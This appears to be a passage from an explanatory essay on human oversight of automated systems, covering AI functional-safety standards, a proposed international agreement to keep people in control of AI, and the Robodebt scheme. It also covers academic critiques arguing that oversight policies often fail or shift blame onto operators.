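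*Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report by the international standards bodies, was a first attempt to fill the gap. It sorts AI in two ways. One is by how well engineers can assure the technology:

- Class I covers AI that developers can assure with existing safety standards.
- Class II covers AI that falls short of those standards, but for which other methods can supply the missing evidence.
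- Class III covers AI for which nobody has identified sufficient methods.

The other scheme classifies AI by how the system uses it. Uses range from deciding when to shut down a plant to roles that cannot affect the safety function, with diagnostics and tools that help engineers write safety software in between. Under this scheme, changing how a plant uses a model is often easier than proving the model safe. An opaque neural network that adjusts a reactor's temperature raises far fewer difficulties if a separate shutdown system keeps the plant safe whatever the network does.

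TR 5469 is informative, so a company cannot be certified against it. The follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to set out requirements.

Carmakers have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which extends two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera that cannot make out a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on setting safety requirements for an AI component, choosing and checking its training data, testing it, monitoring it on the road and arguing that it is safe. Engineers can thus trace a missed pedestrian to a gap in the training data, which they would not find by looking only for electronic faults.

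UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, an independent assessment of that case, and indicators that show whether the case holds up in service. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case must address, but sets no pass mark and prescribes no technology. This suits a field where designs change quickly, but how much compliance shows about safety then depends on the targets a company chooses and the assessor's willingness to challenge them.

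### Advice on industrial control, and a call for a treaty-like agreement

Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several allies gave blunter advice in December 2025, when they published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the computers that run plants, pipelines and power grids. They advise operators to keep a person responsible for decisions, plan for the AI's failure and be able to run the process without it. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions in these settings. The guidance isn't law, but it agrees with the long practice of keeping the systems that control a process separate from those that shut it down.

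Britain has made the broadest proposal. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". The first is that AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and beneficial use. Burnham wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

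The call is not yet binding, and engineers do not know how to guarantee the result its first guardrail describes. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. An agreement could still be useful if it led to measurable requirements, such as how quickly operators must be able to stop a system and how often they must test that ability.

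### Robodebt

Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the Australian government removed human checks from legally regulated decisions about who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held mainly annual figures. The scheme compared fortnightly earnings with the annual figures and, where fortnightly information was missing, spread the annual income evenly over the year.

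In an invented example, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging wrongly puts the student's income at A$500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$300, the student appears to have been overpaid by A$100 a fortnight and to owe A$1,300, but actually owes nothing.

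Before Robodebt, officials who found a mismatch would normally investigate it and could obtain payslips from employers. Robodebt removed most of that work by sending people a letter and leaving them to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they did not respond or could not find the records, the system could calculate a debt by averaging, in many cases without an official looking at the file first.

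The averaging was the central illegality, because the law required evidence of what a person had actually earned, and an average was not enough to establish a debt. Lawyers in the responsible department had warned in 2014 that the proposal appeared to conflict with the legislation. The government conceded the point in a Federal Court case in November 2019. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

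The government repaid what it had taken and cancelled the other debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million under that settlement and, in 2025, a further A$475 million in compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also heard from families of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

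Putting the officials back would have prevented many false debts, because an official with a payslip has evidence that the formula doesn't use. But an official who only checked the arithmetic would have approved the student's A$1,300 debt, because the calculation was correct. Like the software on the Mars lander, the system correctly followed requirements that were wrong. Some officials had used averaging before Robodebt, so a human signature alone did not make the method lawful.

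Today's EU rules would have given uneven protection against Robodebt. The AI Act lists decisions about public benefits, including reclaiming them, as a high-risk use. But it covers only AI, and Robodebt's fixed averaging formula, written by people, probably does not qualify. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. Under it, the government would have needed a law that authorised the decisions and protected the people affected, and Robodebt had no such law. But Article 22 might not have applied if an official had genuinely considered each file and then used the same unlawful formula.

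### Do oversight rules protect people?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they generally rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Research suggests that people do this poorly, so the policies do not provide the protection they promise. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems and blame front-line staff for the results. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people regard human oversight as a panacea.

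Green would replace this with oversight by institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would have a chance to review the case before the agency could go ahead.

The evidence supports Green's view of people's limits in many settings, but not in all. Testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands, while AI helped radiologists in the Swedish trial find more cancers. This variation is a good reason to require evidence about each design, as Green proposes, rather than abandon human review. That evidence would be hardest to get for new systems, which have no track record, but an agency could start by testing whether reviewers catch planted errors.

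In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that an operator with little real control can absorb the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the people in the car, while the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Air France 447 is one of Elish's examples. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) makes the same point about future air taxis, where a person may be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to affect what happens.

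The fatal Uber crash in Tempe fits this description in part. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Some of the blame was fair, because an attentive driver could have stopped in time. Elish's argument is stronger where even a careful person would have failed. In Tempe, anyone who waited for the car's alert could not have stopped in time. A legal duty to oversee a system should therefore come with proof that an attentive person can carry it out in the time available.

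Defenders of human oversight reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person may also be there to give reasons, treat the people affected with dignity, take responsibility or slow a process down. They criticise lawmakers for requiring a human without specifying which of these jobs the human should do. A benefits officer who does not improve the system's accuracy can still listen to a claimant, explain a refusal and take responsibility for it.

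A right to contest a decision is a weak way to catch individual errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system makes 1,000 unlawful decisions a year, one in ten of the people affected complains, and reviewers uphold 60% of the complaints. Only 60 decisions, or 6%, get corrected. But an automated system repeats the same mistake in every similar case, so one successful complaint can expose all the others. This is less likely with errors by individual clerks, because each may have its own cause.

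The advantage depends on the organisation acting on what it learns. In 2017, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in several Robodebt cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, the rulings were not published, and the scheme continued for more than two years. The right to contest worked for those few people, and another individual's court case finally forced the government to concede. A rule requiring agencies to report such rulings and review every decision made in the same way would have helped the other 433,000 people more than an official's signature on each letter.
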